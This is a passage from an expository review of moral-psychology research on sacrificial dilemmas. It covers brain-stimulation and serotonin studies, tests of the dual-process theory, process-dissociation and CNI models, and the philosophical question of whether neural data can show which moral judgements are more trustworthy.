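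Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues (2014), in *TMS affects moral judgment, showing the role of DLPFC and TPJ*, found what the dual-process theory predicts. They analysed 16 people, about half of whom received pulses over the right dlPFC and the rest over the right TPJ. Everyone judged whether the acts in Greene's 2001 stories were "appropriate", and received three quick pulses 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds after the question appeared. People rejected about 80% of the personal acts when the pulses hit the dlPFC at 2.5 seconds, compared with about 60% at the other three times. Pulses over the TPJ at 2.5 seconds seemed to make people reject more impersonal acts, but Jeurissen and colleagues say this result is less reliable.

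The dlPFC result is shaky too. With four time points and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

The key comparison had a p-value of about 0.015, which misses the 0.0125 threshold set by a simple correction for four tests. Each person saw only about six personal dilemmas at each time point, so the jump from 60% to 80% is roughly one extra refusal per person. The 2001 set includes stories like the one about the hated boss, which nearly everyone rejects. The team randomised the timing separately for each person, so a few extra stories of that kind at 2.5 seconds could produce much of the effect.

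Kuehne, Heimrath and colleagues (2015), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of the Left Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Shifts Preference*, applied weak current to the left side. Half of the 54 volunteers received excitatory current and half received inhibitory current. Everyone also had a sham session about a week before or after. The volunteers marked a line to rate how appropriate the sacrifice was in each of 11 personal dilemmas. Excitatory current lowered the ratings by 12%, although it was expected to raise them, and inhibitory current made no difference.

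In a larger experiment, *tDCS Over DLPFC Leads to Less Utilitarian Response in Moral-Personal Judgment* (Zheng, Lu and Huang, 2018) divided 100 people into five groups. Exciting the right dlPFC while inhibiting the left made people rate sacrifices in personal dilemmas as less appropriate, by about 1.6 points on a 10-point scale. The reverse arrangement had no effect, so the study didn't reproduce Kuehne's result for the left side. Current over the TPJ didn't change people's answers to dilemmas either, which makes sense if the region matters mainly for judging intentions. The reported statistics treat the 100 people's answers to four stories of each kind as answers from 400 independent people, which makes the dlPFC result look more certain than it is.

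| Study | Stimulation | People | Question | Utilitarian answers | Dual-process prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tassy and colleagues | Magnetic, disrupts right dlPFC | 24 | Acceptable? | More | Fewer |
| Tassy and colleagues | The same | The same 24 | Would you? | Fewer, mainly on slow dilemmas | Fewer |
| Jeurissen and colleagues | Magnetic, disrupts right dlPFC | About 8 | Appropriate? | Fewer, at one of four time points | Fewer |
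| Kuehne and colleagues | Current, excites left dlPFC | 27 | How appropriate? | Lower ratings | Higher ratings |
| Zheng and colleagues | Current, excites right and inhibits left dlPFC | 20, and 20 given sham | How appropriate? | Lower ratings | Unclear, because the two sides change in opposite directions |

The wording of the question explains only some of this disagreement. Tassy's two questions produced opposite shifts in the same people, so results from only one of them could easily mislead. However, disrupting the right dlPFC increased approval in Tassy's study and decreased it in Jeurissen's, even though "acceptable" and "appropriate" are close in meaning.

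Another possible explanation is that the two teams disrupted different tissue. Jeurissen's target was about two centimetres from Tassy's, and Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that different parts of the frontal cortex may have different functions. Tassy's target was the right dlPFC location that Greene's team had reported in 2001, where activity differed between kinds of dilemma in only one of that study's two experiments. Neither team deliberately targeted the part of the dlPFC that was more active during utilitarian answers in 2004, so neither experiment closely tests the claim that most needs testing.

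Kuehne and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. The dlPFC may bring emotion into moral judgement, as Tassy's team thinks. Or exciting the left side may suppress the right side, which controls emotion, in which case the result supports the dual-process theory. Nobody measured activity on the right side, so the second explanation is only a possibility. If supporters of the theory can appeal to such suppression whenever a result seems to contradict it, experiments like this can't count against the theory.

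### How far to trust the stimulation

Zheng and colleagues suggest that Tassy and Jeurissen may have got conflicting results because their samples were small. That seems the most likely explanation, but larger samples would not remove doubts about stimulation with weak current.

The sponge electrodes in Kuehne's and Zheng's studies measured 35 square centimetres, so the current reached much more than the dlPFC. The current also passed through a second electrode, which in Kuehne's study was over the right parietal cortex, near the TPJ. The labels "excitatory" and "inhibitory" come mainly from studies of movement and sensation, and Kuehne and colleagues note that the pattern often does not hold in studies of thinking.

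Magnetic pulses are more precise, but their effects can spread along the fibres that connect the target to other regions. Researchers can measure this spread. *Rapid rTPJ-driven cortical interactions encode malicious intentions during implicit moral evaluation* (2026) combines pulses over the right TPJ with electrical recordings from the scalp to track how the region interacts with other brain regions when people see someone cause harm.

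No large meta-analysis covers dlPFC stimulation and sacrificial dilemmas, so the best evidence on reliability comes from related tasks. Yuan, Tolomeo and colleagues (2021), in *tDCS effect on prosocial behavior*, pooled experiments that applied weak current and measured helpful or generous behaviour. They found that excitatory current increased such behaviour by about 0.27 standard deviations. *Is the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex causally implicated in prosocial behaviour?* is a meta-analysis of 33 papers on stimulating the right dlPFC during games with real money. The published results suggest that excitation makes people less selfish and inhibition makes them more selfish. But there were strong signs that studies without an effect had gone unpublished, and after a correction for this, the evidence favoured no effect by about four to one. The correction reduced the estimated effects of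 both magnetic stimulation and weak current.

The dlPFC's role in working memory is much better established than its role in moral judgement, yet Jiang, Jones and von Bastian (2024), in *TDCS over PPC or DLPFC does not improve visual working memory capacity*, found no benefit from weak current over the region. They preregistered their plan, so they couldn't choose the analysis after seeing the data. If weak current over the dlPFC doesn't reliably change working memory, a 12% change in ratings of imagined killings needs to be replicated before anyone bases a theory on it.

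### Serotonin and the aversion to harm

Serotonin is a chemical messenger that affects mood and the response to threats. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a common type of antidepressant, slow its removal from the gaps between neurons. In 2010, Molly Crockett and three colleagues gave healthy volunteers single doses of three treatments on separate occasions: the SSRI citalopram, a placebo, and a drug that acts mainly on another messenger, noradrenaline. After citalopram, the volunteers were more likely to judge it wrong to harm one person to save several when the harm was personal, as in the footbridge dilemma, but not in dilemmas like the trolley.

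They also played the ultimatum game, and citalopram made them less likely to reject unfair offers. The vmPFC patients showed the opposite pattern, accepting more sacrifices and rejecting more unfair offers. Crockett proposes that serotonin increases the aversion to harming people, and that rejecting an offer harms the other player by costing them money. If vmPFC damage reduces that aversion, this one change could explain the patients' behaviour in both tasks. Both effects of citalopram were larger in people who scored high on a measure of empathy.

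A later experiment replaced imagined killings with real, mildly painful electric shocks. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, asked people to choose between smaller sums of money with fewer shocks and larger sums with more shocks. The shocks went either to themselves or to a stranger, and the person choosing always got the money. The team described the choices with a simple model:

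value of the more harmful option = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

The number κ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much someone minds causing the harm. Suppose a person can accept or decline an extra £5 for ten extra shocks. With an invented κ of 0.25, the offer is worth 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 10 = 1.25, so the person accepts. With a κ of 0.4, it is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, so the person declines.

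Citalopram increased κ, which supports the 2010 result with choices that had real consequences. But κ rose for shocks to the volunteers themselves as well as to strangers, so the drug seems to affect how much people mind harm in general, not a specifically moral concern. Without drugs, most people give up more money to spare a stranger pain than to spare themselves. Levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, reduced that difference.

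Serotonin may also affect people's answers to dilemmas in a way that has little to do with concern for victims. The review *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes the hypothesis that serotonin makes people and animals hold back when they expect something unpleasant. In most sacrificial dilemmas, refusing to sacrifice someone means doing nothing. A drug that made people hesitate before any unpleasant act would therefore produce more deontological answers even if their concern for the victim stayed the same. Citalopram did slow people's choices in the 2015 experiment. Dilemmas in which saving the one person requires action would be a good test of this explanation.

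Studies of other drugs complicate the idea that emotion makes people refuse to cause harm. Lorazepam, which reduces anxiety, made people more willing to accept harm in a study led by Adam Perkins, which fits the dual-process theory. But in a 2013 study led by Sylvia Terbeck, propranolol, which dampens the bodily effects of adrenaline such as a racing heart, made people less willing to accept personal harms. If bodily arousal stopped people from pushing the man, damping it should have made them more willing. *Moral Judgment*, a review concerned with multiple sclerosis, lists several other kinds of drug and hormone that change people's answers, and reports that the direction of the change varies between studies.

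Drug trials also have weaknesses that stimulation doesn't share. A single dose of an SSRI can cause nausea, which may let volunteers guess what they have taken and could make a gruesome story more unpleasant. The immediate effects of these drugs differ from their effects after weeks of treatment, so the 2010 experiment doesn't show how patients on antidepressants judge dilemmas.

Some philosophers nonetheless drew practical conclusions from the citalopram evidence. John Harris and Sarah Chan worried that making people more averse to harming others would have bad effects, and asked whether the passenger who overpowered a terrorist on Flight 253 in 2009 would have acted if he had shared that aversion. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the evidence concerned imagined harm to innocent people, often in cases with no agreed answer. The other passengers held back because they were afraid, not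 because they thought it would be wrong to tackle the terrorist.

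## What a utilitarian answer to a dilemma measures

People refused more sacrifices after taking citalopram, but their answers can't show why. Most scanning and patient studies have the same problem, because researchers record whether a person accepted a sacrifice and then infer how the person reached that answer. When the answer is utilitarian, they usually infer that the person deliberated, and sometimes also that the person wanted to do as much good as possible. Psychologists have tested both inferences without looking at the brain.

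### Answering while distracted

If people need deliberate control to accept a sacrifice, distracting them should interfere with that control. As Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* explains, Greene and his colleagues expected distraction to make utilitarian answers rarer and slower. In their 2008 experiment, high-conflict dilemmas appeared on a screen one character at a time while a stream of digits ran underneath. In one condition, people had to press a key whenever they saw a 5.

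The distraction slowed only the utilitarian answers, and Greene relied on this result when he replied to McGuire and colleagues. The slowing also appeared in an analysis by dilemma, which guards against the flaw in the 2001 response times. But people accepted as many sacrifices with the distraction as without it. Perhaps they took the extra time they needed and reached the same answer. That would fit the dual-process theory, but it doesn't help much with the studies of injury and stimulation, which mostly measure how often people accept sacrifices rather than how fast they do so.

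Later experiments on how often people accept sacrificing one person to save others have given mixed results. In 2014, Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon had people memorise a pattern of dots before each dilemma. With a harder pattern, fewer people accepted killing one person to save five, but the pattern made no difference when the sacrifice would save 500. This seems to support the theory, provided that very large numbers make the utilitarian answer easy. Quinlan and Cohen describe a rival interpretation, in which the number of lives mattered only when people were distracted or hurried. If comparing numbers takes undistracted thought, the number should have mattered more to people who had time to think.

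*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög et al., 2016), the largest of these experiments, found no significant effect of time pressure. The 543 people who had to answer quickly gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time, and the 559 who had to wait did so 45.3% of the time. This small difference was in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. Distraction also made no significant difference in a separate comparison of 143 people with 168. A meta-analysis of 68 published results from 14,003 people covered distraction, time limits, mental fatigue and prompts to think harder or less hard. The average effect was in the direction the theory predicts, but it wasn't significant, even when the analysis covered only high-conflict personal dilemmas.

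The evidence from differences between people is stronger. In *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2021) link utilitarian answers to reasoning ability and a deliberative style of thinking, and several earlier studies found similar correlations. But people who like to reason may also have different first reactions, so these correlations don't show that they reason their way to the answer when they face a dilemma.

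### First answers and second thoughts

Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) tested the order of events more directly. They asked people for the first answer that came to mind, under time pressure and with a distracting task, then asked the same question again without either. If utilitarian answers come from overriding an initial aversion, most people who ended up accepting a sacrifice should have refused it at first.

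| First answer | Answer after reflection | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | About 74% |
| Refuse | Accept | About 11% |
| Refuse | Refuse | About 10% |
| Accept | Refuse | About 5% (the remainder) |

In about 87% of the cases that ended in acceptance (74 ÷ (74 + 11)), the first response was also acceptance. Bago and De Neys conclude that people usually reach the utilitarian answer intuitively.

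The table also gives some support to Greene. Half of the initial refusals turned into acceptances, whereas only about one in sixteen of the initial acceptances turned into refusals. So when reflection changed an answer, it tended to favour the utilitarian one. Many of these stories were probably easy to accept, since 85% of the final answers were utilitarian, far more than healthy people usually give to high-conflict dilemmas.

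People who refuse also seem to notice straight away that there is a case for accepting. *Dual processes and moral conflict* describes three studies in which people answered dilemmas while doing a demanding task. They were less confident, and found the decision harder, when the number of lives at stake conflicted with a moral rule than when both favoured the same answer. The extra task didn't make them less sensitive to the conflict. In 2017, Burcu Gürçay and Jonathan Baron reached a similar view from response times and mouse movements. They think both answers are available from the beginning, and that people decide by weighing them against each other.

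Greene has accepted much of this. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he grants that sacrificial dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks that emotion and reasoning contribute through distinct processes, and that the patients are the best evidence for this. That's a reasonable retreat, because vmPFC damage seems to make people accept more sacrifices and basolateral amygdala damage seems to make them accept fewer, which is hard to explain unless several things contribute to the answer. But the patients don't show that any of these contributions is slow or deliberate. Without that claim, it's also less clear why activity in the dlPFC, a region for deliberate control, accompanied utilitarian answers in the 2004 study.

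### Concern for everyone's welfare

If utilitarian answers to dilemmas express even a weak form of the utilitarian's equal concern for everyone, the people who give them should also be more inclined to help distant strangers. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) tested this in four online studies of Americans, reported in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*. Participants answered personal dilemmas, including the footbridge case, and then other questions.

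| People | Measure compared with accepting sacrifices | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 194 | Tolerance of professional wrongdoing, such as padding an expense account | 0.25 |
| 283 | Amount given to charity from an imagined $100 bonus | −0.12 |
| 283 | Identification with all of humanity | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 190 | Belief in duties to poor foreigners and future generations | 0.01 |
| 232 | Thinking it wrong to favour oneself, one's family or one's country over the greater good | No significant correlation |

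People who accepted more sacrifices were, if anything, a little less altruistic and more tolerant of petty fraud. The link with fraud was partly due to psychopathic traits, but controlling for them didn't reveal any hidden link with altruism.

These were short questionnaires, and unreliable measures can hide a real correlation. But a correlation of 0.01 among 190 people makes a true correlation above about 0.15 unlikely on those measures. The measures of altruism also correlated with one another. People who believed in duties to poor foreigners and future generations said they would give away much more of the imaginary bonus (a correlation of 0.49), so the questionnaires can't have been extremely unreliable.

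The last study also let people donate part of a real bonus of up to a dollar. Those who accepted sacrifices in the dilemmas gave no more or less than others, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Real donations didn't correlate with the other measure of concern for the greater good either, and 41% of people gave nothing, perhaps because giving so little seemed pointless.

Kahane mentions other signs of partiality. How often people accept sacrifices depends heavily on whether the victim is a relative or a stranger, and a compatriot or a foreigner. Ordinary people also accept more sacrifices when they themselves would benefit.

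### Harming for the greater good and helping impartially

Kahane, Everett and colleagues argue in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017) that utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality in two ways. It permits, and sometimes requires, harming innocent people for a better result (*instrumental harm*), and it requires us to count everyone's welfare equally (*impartial beneficence*). Their example is the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, who has drawn protests for defending the killing of some severely disabled babies and followers for urging people in rich countries to give far more to the world's poor.

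The team built a questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, to measure the two attitudes separately. They started with 94 statements and asked 11 moral philosophers, including Singer and several opponents of utilitarianism, how well each statement distinguished utilitarians from other people. That left 77 statements. The team had 960 people rate these and looked for groups of statements that people tended to agree or disagree with together. Some of the statements they kept were about harming an innocent person to help several others, and others were about obligations such as giving away money that one doesn't really need.

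The two attitudes were independent among ordinary people. Those who scored high on impartial beneficence had more empathy and identified more with humanity as a whole, while those high on instrumental harm had less empathy and more psychopathic traits. Among moral philosophers the two attitudes were correlated, presumably because philosophers, unlike most people, have a theory that connects them.

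Sacrificial dilemmas mostly measure acceptance of instrumental harm. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this research, answers to them correlated with that attitude but not reliably with impartial beneficence. This distinction helps explain the results from vmPFC patients, who accepted more sacrifices in the dilemma studies and worked less for a stranger in the handgrip study. If the two attitudes are independent, an injury could raise one and lower the other.

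### Process dissociation

Kahane's team had correlated other attitudes with how often people accepted sacrifices. That rate is ambiguous, because someone can accept a sacrifice out of strong concern for the people it would save or weak concern about harming the victim. Conway and Gawronski (2013) separate these two concerns in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, using *process dissociation*, a method first developed for studying memory.

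The method needs pairs of stories. In one story of each pair, the harm serves the greater good, as in the footbridge case. In the other, the same kind of harm doesn't, for example because pushing the man would only save the trolley from a dent (an invented case). The model then assumes the following about each answer:

1. With probability U, concern for the outcome decides it. The person rejects the pointless harm and accepts the useful one.
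2. Otherwise, with probability D, aversion to harm decides it, and the person rejects the harm in both kinds of story.
3. If neither decides it, the person accepts the harm.

People therefore reject pointless harm at a rate of U + (1 − U)D, because both concerns count against it. They reject useful harm at a rate of only (1 − U)D. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives U, and dividing the second rate by (1 − U) gives D. Here are two invented groups:

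| | Rejects pointless harm | Rejects useful harm | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 40% | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.67 |
| Group B | 50% | 40% | 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 | 0.40 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.44 |

Both groups accept 60% of the sacrifices, so an ordinary dilemma study would find no difference between them. But Group A cares a good deal about outcomes and dislikes doing harm, while Group B cares little about either and accepts half of the harms that do no good.

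Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting task lowered U without changing D, while an exercise meant to increase empathy raised D without changing U, as the dual-process theory predicts. But a pooled analysis of 12 such results, from 2,577 people, found no significant effect of making people think more or less, so the finding about distraction is less secure.

Paul Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood, Greene and a fourth researcher then used the method to answer Kahane's team in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (2018). They reproduced many of the 2015 findings when they simply counted how often people accepted sacrifices. When they estimated U and D separately, antisocial traits went with a lower D, not with a higher U. Analyses with a related model even suggested that more psychopathic people are *less* sensitive to consequences. Moral philosophers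 who called themselves consequentialists were also especially likely to accept sacrifices, so the answers have some relation to the theory.

Conway and colleagues conclude that sacrificial judgments reflect genuine moral concern in both philosophers and ordinary people. They also say they never meant "utilitarian judgment" to imply anything about a person's motives. They use the label for any answer that favours the greater good.

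The two sides disagree less than their titles imply. Kahane's team had shown that accepting a sacrifice is a poor guide to whether someone wants to help strangers. Conway's team showed that concern about outcomes is one reason people accept, and that researchers can partly separate it from indifference to harm. Both findings can be true, because someone can want five people to live rather than one without thinking that a stranger's welfare matters as much as their own.

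### What this means for the patients

Process dissociation should be ideal for studying brain injury. If vmPFC damage weakens an aversion to harm, patients should have a low D and a normal U. The Iowa and Italian teams did their main studies before the method existed, but the Iowa study included low-conflict stories in which the harm had no good justification. These might be used for a rough calculation.

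The six Iowa patients accepted 70.5% of the high-conflict sacrifices, so they rejected 29.5%, and they rejected every low-conflict act. That gives

U = 1.00 − 0.295 = 0.705

D = 0.295 ÷ (1 − 0.705) = 1

Healthy people accepted roughly 34% of the same sacrifices and almost none of the low-conflict acts, so their U is about 0.34 and their D is also about 1. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the injury doubled the patients' concern for outcomes and left their aversion to harm at its maximum. This is the opposite of what the Iowa team concluded, and it's hard to believe of people with blunted guilt and empathy.

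The calculation goes wrong because the low-conflict stories described acts so bad that even someone with a weak aversion to harm would reject them. Whenever people reject all of these pointless harms, the formula makes D equal to 1 (unless U is already 1). The low-conflict stories were also entirely different from the high-conflict ones. A proper test would need matched pairs of stories in which a fair number of healthy people accept the pointless harm. Until patients take such a test, their answers to the standard dilemmas could reflect less aversion to harm, more concern for outcomes or both. Other evidence, such as their weak arousal at upsetting pictures, favours less aversion to harm.

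### Adding a preference for doing nothing

Someone who is merely reluctant to act, as people on citalopram may have been, will look like a deontologist in most sacrificial dilemmas. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CNI model, which accounts for this by separately estimating sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

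The model needs four versions of each story. A moral norm forbids acting in two of them, as in the footbridge case, and requires acting in the other two, for example to stop someone from torturing a prisoner. Within each pair, acting does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other. In the model, consequences decide the answer with probability C. If they don't, the norm decides it with probability N. If neither does, the person does nothing with probability I and otherwise acts. The last column of the table uses invented values of 0.3 for C, 0.4 for N and 0.5 for I.

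| The norm | Acting would do | Chance of doing nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids acting | More good than harm | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.49 |
| Forbids acting | More harm than good | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.79 |
| Requires acting | More good than harm | (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.21 |
| Requires acting | More harm than good | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.51 |

Researchers work backwards from the rates. Subtracting the first row from the second gives C = 0.79 − 0.49 = 0.30. Subtracting the third row from the first and dividing by (1 − C) gives N = 0.28 ÷ 0.70 = 0.40. That leaves I = 0.21 ÷ 0.42 = 0.50.

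*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025), an article on the news site PsyPost, reports a study that shows what the model can add. Thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to norms but did not change their sensitivity to consequences (C) or their preference for inaction. If deliberation mainly supported utilitarian answers, it should have raised C.

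A study usually includes too few dilemmas to estimate the model's three quantities for each person, so researchers estimate them for groups. That would work poorly for six patients who differ widely from one another. Baron and his colleague Geoffrey Goodwin also criticised the model, and *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* defends it against their criticisms. One difficulty is that a preference for inaction isn't clearly separate from morality. Someone who agrees with Foot about the duties to help and not to injure will often have a moral reason to do nothing, and the model could count some of that reasoning as mere reluctance to act.

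### Whether the labels assume the theory

Quinlan and Cohen don't think that these models solve the basic problem. They argue that anyone who classifies answers as utilitarian or deontological, and treats the labels as evidence of how people decided, relies on three untested assumptions:

- *Exclusivity*: people use only these two kinds of reasoning. Nobody answers at random or asks, for instance, what a good person would do.
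- *Prescription*: each kind of reasoning always leads to the same answer, so that weighing consequences always favours the sacrifice.
- *Infallibility*: people never make mistakes in carrying out either kind of reasoning.

If half of the people in a study accept the sacrifice, researchers can't conclude from that alone that half reasoned about consequences and half followed a rule. The same result would appear if everyone had tossed a coin, or if everyone had reasoned about consequences but made many mistakes.

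The objection also applies to process dissociation. People who toss a coin reject 50% of pointless harms and 50% of useful ones, which gives a U of 0 and a D of 0.5, so they would appear to have a fair amount of deontological inclination. Less noise also distorts the results. If Group A in the earlier example answered at random a fifth of the time, its rejection rates would change from 80% and 40% to 74% and 42%, and its U would fall from 0.40 to 0.32. Brain-damaged patients who lose concentration would therefore look less concerned about outcomes than they are.

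Quinlan and Cohen also argue that the dual-process theory is circular. In their view, Greene's team assumed in 2004 that accepting a sacrifice comes from utilitarian reasoning, found that the dlPFC was more active when people accepted, and took this as evidence that the region supports utilitarian reasoning. They cite a 2010 scanning study by Shenhav and Greene as another example of how the theory accommodates inconvenient results. People's tendency towards utilitarian answers correlated with activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, which nobody had predicted, and not in the parts of the dlPFC that the theory had emphasised. Shenhav and Greene offered several explanations afterwards.

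One good reply from defenders of the theory is that the label can describe the answer alone, leaving experiments to test whether the person deliberated. The circularity charge therefore applies to the many papers that infer a person's reasoning from their answer, but not to the classification itself.

The theory also made predictions about distraction and vmPFC patients that could have failed. Quinlan and Cohen themselves argue that experiments on response speed and distraction contradict the theory, and it's hard to see how evidence could contradict an unfalsifiable theory. A fairer complaint would be that the theory is too vague about how the two processes compete, so its supporters can explain many different results after the event. But Greene abandoned the contrast between fast and slow processes, which suggests that evidence does eventually change the theory.

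Defenders can also reply that every statistical model simplifies. Researchers could add a term for random error to process dissociation and then measure the errors. But this wouldn't help the older patient studies, which used too few kinds of story to separate error from anything else.

Quinlan and Cohen prefer a single-process theory, which Cohen developed and calls *psychological value theory*. On this account, people choose the option they value more, much as they choose between other things. Their sense of each option's value varies from moment to moment, so they sample it repeatedly until one option is clearly ahead. Decisions are slow and inconsistent when the values are close. People are less willing to push the man than to hit the switch because they begin with a stronger bias towards doing nothing.

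The theory makes precise predictions of both choices and response times, and Quinlan and Cohen report that it explains over 90% of the variation in their data. But that explanation depends heavily on the bias. Something has to make people more reluctant to push than to press a switch, and the obvious candidate is horror at pushing a man to his death. If so, the single process still has an emotional input that brain damage could remove, and the patient evidence doesn't count against either theory.

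### Imagined and real choices

All of these methods rely on imagined cases. Dries Bostyn and two colleagues (2018) tested a real one. Each person sat in a laboratory with two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The person was told that the five mice would get a painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds, and that pressing a button would send it to the single mouse instead. Other people read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

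Thirty-four percent of the participants who only imagined the choice said they would leave the five mice to be shocked, while 16% of those who faced the cages did so. Earlier questionnaires measuring participants' willingness to accept sacrifices in ordinary dilemmas didn't predict who pressed the button. Bostyn's team concluded that a real utilitarian choice comes from concern for the greater good and not from a lack of empathy.

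Quinlan and Cohen object that this again treats an answer as proof of a kind of reasoning. People in the experiment chose one option more often when the situation was real, but a shift in bias could explain that without any change in how they reasoned. Some psychologists who commented on the study thought dilemmas were never much good for finding out who will accept a sacrifice, and are better for finding out when people accept one.

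The result is also hard to extend to the dilemmas that matter most in brain research. Pressing a button to redirect a shock is more like the trolley case than the footbridge case, and patients with vmPFC damage answer cases like the trolley normally. Staging the footbridge case would be unethical, but researchers could change the mouse experiment so that people had to pick up the single mouse and put it in the path of the shock. If patients with vmPFC damage were more willing than others to do that, it would be much harder to argue that their injuries had only made them more candid about hypothetical killings.

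## Whether the kind of brain process makes a moral judgement better or worse

Suppose all the disputed evidence had supported Greene, and emotion did produce most refusals to push the man while deliberate reasoning produced most acceptances. Researchers would then know how people reach each answer, but not yet which answer is right. Greene and Peter Singer think findings like these give us good reason to trust deontological answers less than utilitarian ones. Berker disagrees, because he thinks every decent argument for that conclusion would work just as well without the neuroscience.

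### Checking sums and checking verdicts

The objection to moving straight from brain data to an evaluation goes like this:

1. Brain data, together with other evidence, can indicate which process produced a judgement.
2. A process is reliable if it usually produces correct judgements.
3. To find out whether it does, someone has to compare its judgements with an independent standard.
4. Brain data describe the process and don't contain that standard.

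So brain data alone can't show whether a process is reliable. In *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane (2018) similarly think we could assess a neural process only by using ordinary moral reflection to decide whether the judgements it produces are any good. That brings in disputed moral claims, and it can become circular. If researchers call a process reliable because it produces refusals to push, they can't then defend the refusals on the grounds that a reliable process produced them.

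For comparison, suppose that people do 200 sums in a scanner and that some brain region is active during half of them.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 90 | 10 |
| Region not active | 60 | 40 |

Activity in this region is a useful sign of good reasoning. Suppose Ann and Ben give different answers to a new sum that nobody has checked, and the region was active only in Ann. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that only Ann is right is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the chance that only Ben is right is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. So we can conclude, without redoing the sum, that Ann is six times as likely as Ben to be right. But the researchers could learn what the activity meant only because they could check the first 200 sums by arithmetic.

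Now replace the sums with dilemmas like the footbridge, and suppose the numbers come out the same.

| | Refuse to push | Agree to push |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 90 | 10 |
| Region not active | 60 | 40 |

If refusing is right, people judge correctly 90% of the time when the region is active and 60% of the time when it isn't, so the activity is a sign of good judgement. If pushing is right, the figures are 10% and 40%, so the same activity is a sign of bad judgement. Scanning more people would make these percentages more precise, but it wouldn't show whether refusing or pushing is right.

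Reliability may not be all that matters. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane note that many philosophers also want a justified judgement to respond to the right reasons. We would still need a standard, but for deciding which reasons are the right ones.

An argument can still combine a scientific premise with a moral one. Greene has complained that Berker treats him as drawing moral conclusions directly from neuroscience, and both he and Singer accept that they need a moral premise. The harder question is which premise to add. *Critical neuroscience—or critical science?* (2014) points out that linking a judgement to a brain area has no prescriptive force in itself, but that the argument becomes complete if we assume that a moral theory should meet the demands of rationality. This assumption helps Greene only if activity in regions like the dlPFC is a sign of rationality in the sense of getting things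 right. But those regions support working memory, which people also use to plan wrongdoing such as burglary.

Demaree-Cotton and Kahane also doubt that brain processes are the right things to evaluate. The amygdala may help one person to see that an act is abhorrent and make another hostile to outsiders, so it makes little sense to ask whether amygdala activity is reliable in general. The same mental process can also use different neurons in different people, which seems irrelevant to the quality of their judgements if they weigh the same evidence in the same way. On this view, brain data bear on the quality of a judgement only once they are translated into a psychological claim, such as "she didn't take his intention into account".

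### Where a standard might come from

*Archimedes in the Lab* argues that a purely scientific test of moral reasoning would have to be morally neutral and also separate good moral reasoning from bad. A test is morally neutral if neither its validity nor its application depends on any moral belief. It's easy to meet either condition alone. Response time is a neutral measure but doesn't obviously separate good reasoning from bad, while "reasoning that respects people's rights" separates them but isn't neutral.

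One could give up the idea that "better" means "more likely to be correct". Bruni, Mameli and Rini examine this option in *The Science of Morality and Its Normative Implications* (2014), using a proposal by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who suspects that human brains share a built-in set of moral responses. He hopes scientists will identify these responses and people will then follow them more consciously, which he thinks could prevent a lot of suffering and war.

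Bruni and colleagues ask what sort of "ought" is meant in the claim that we ought to follow the built-in principles. If it's a moral one, something has to justify the claim, and appealing to the principles themselves would be circular. If the claim is only that following them would reduce conflict, it needs evidence about how societies fare when people follow them, which history and social science might provide but brain scans can't. Principles that evolved in small bands might well cause conflict in a modern city.

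Another possible standard is agreement. Researchers could test each process on cases where nearly everyone gives the same verdict, then trust whichever process matched that verdict most often to judge disputed cases. Existing results allow a crude version of this test for people without a working vmPFC. They gave the usual verdict as often as other people on low-conflict dilemmas but less often on failed poisonings, so if anything, the test counts against trusting their judgement in disputed cases.

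But Demaree-Cotton and Kahane doubt that a process reliable on agreed cases must also be reliable on disputed ones. Someone who never makes a mistake adding single digits may still be bad at long division. Measuring reliability by agreement also favours conformity, because a process that only repeated what one's neighbours think would get a perfect score.

A more promising idea starts from the finding that the brain has no separate moral centre. If moral judgement relies on general abilities, such as working out what other people believe, researchers can test those abilities on questions with known answers. These tests provide an independent standard for how well someone handles the information that goes into a moral judgement, but they don't show whether the person weighs that information correctly.

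### How neutral the experiments are

The experiments that supply the brain data also depend on judgements about morality, though more modest ones. Kahane and Shackel (2010), in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, say that the neuroscience of morality studies people's moral beliefs, not moral theories, just as the neuroscience of mathematics doesn't study numbers. But to study a belief, researchers have to know which belief it is. Kahane and Shackel argue that several studies failed to establish this because they sorted their dilemmas by measures that ignored what the dilemmas were about.

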